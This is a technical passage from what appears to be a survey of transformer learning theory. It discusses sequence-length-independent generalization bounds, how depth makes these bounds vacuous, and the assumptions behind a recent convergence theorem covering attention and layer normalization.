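In generalization theory, long sequences are less of a problem than depth. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022) proved norm-based bounds for transformers that grow only logarithmically with sequence length. Like Bartlett and colleagues, they replace the infinite family of networks with a finite cover.

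This argument works well for attention because attention weights add up to 1. If every value vector is off by at most 0.01, their weighted average is also off by at most 0.01, however many tokens there are. The logarithm remains because the cover has to be accurate for all tokens at once. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) removes the logarithm by using covers whose size does not depend on the number of tokens.

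Depth is still a problem because later layers can amplify errors from earlier ones, so the bound again contains a product of layer constants. If those constants are as large as the ones that gave 10²⁶⁴, the bound is vacuous.

The grid argument uses only the logarithm of the parameter-side constant. If this constant is also about 10²⁶⁴, it adds 608 per parameter to the natural logarithm of the grid size. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 145 million parameters and 2.8 billion training tokens, this term alone gives a bound of about 4 on the generalization gap, which is also vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. With a constant of 10, the term would give 0.24. Both calculations assume that the tokens are independent examples, which they are not, and leave out the other terms in the grid's size.

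### Convergence theorems that include attention

Standard optimization theory needs a smoothness constant, and attention and normalization both affect it. The second derivative of the one-coordinate version of normalization, z/√(z² + ε), reaches about 86,000 when ε is 10⁻⁵. When ε = 0, the function jumps from −1 to 1 at z = 0, so it has no smoothness constant.

Wang's June 2026 theorem covers complete transformers with several layers of multi-head attention, residual connections, feed-forward blocks and layer normalization before each block. Wang proves that each component's derivatives grow at most polynomially with the weights, and that sums, products and compositions preserve this property. As with the other networks the theorem covers, the weights provably stay in a bounded region until the gradient is small. Alimisis and colleagues' loss-dependent curvature bound covers only a simplified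 transformer with one attention layer.

Wang finds that, under a standard random initialization and some further assumptions about scale, the guaranteed step size depends on the depth and the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, not on the largest width. This matters for transformers because their feed-forward blocks are usually several times wider than their token vectors.

The theorem's width condition is unrealistic for transformers too. For 1,000 examples with 768 values each, the last feed-forward block would need more than 768,000 hidden neurons, compared with 3,072 in the smallest GPT-2. The theorem also assumes squared error and full-dataset gradients, whereas developers train language models with cross-entropy and small batches.
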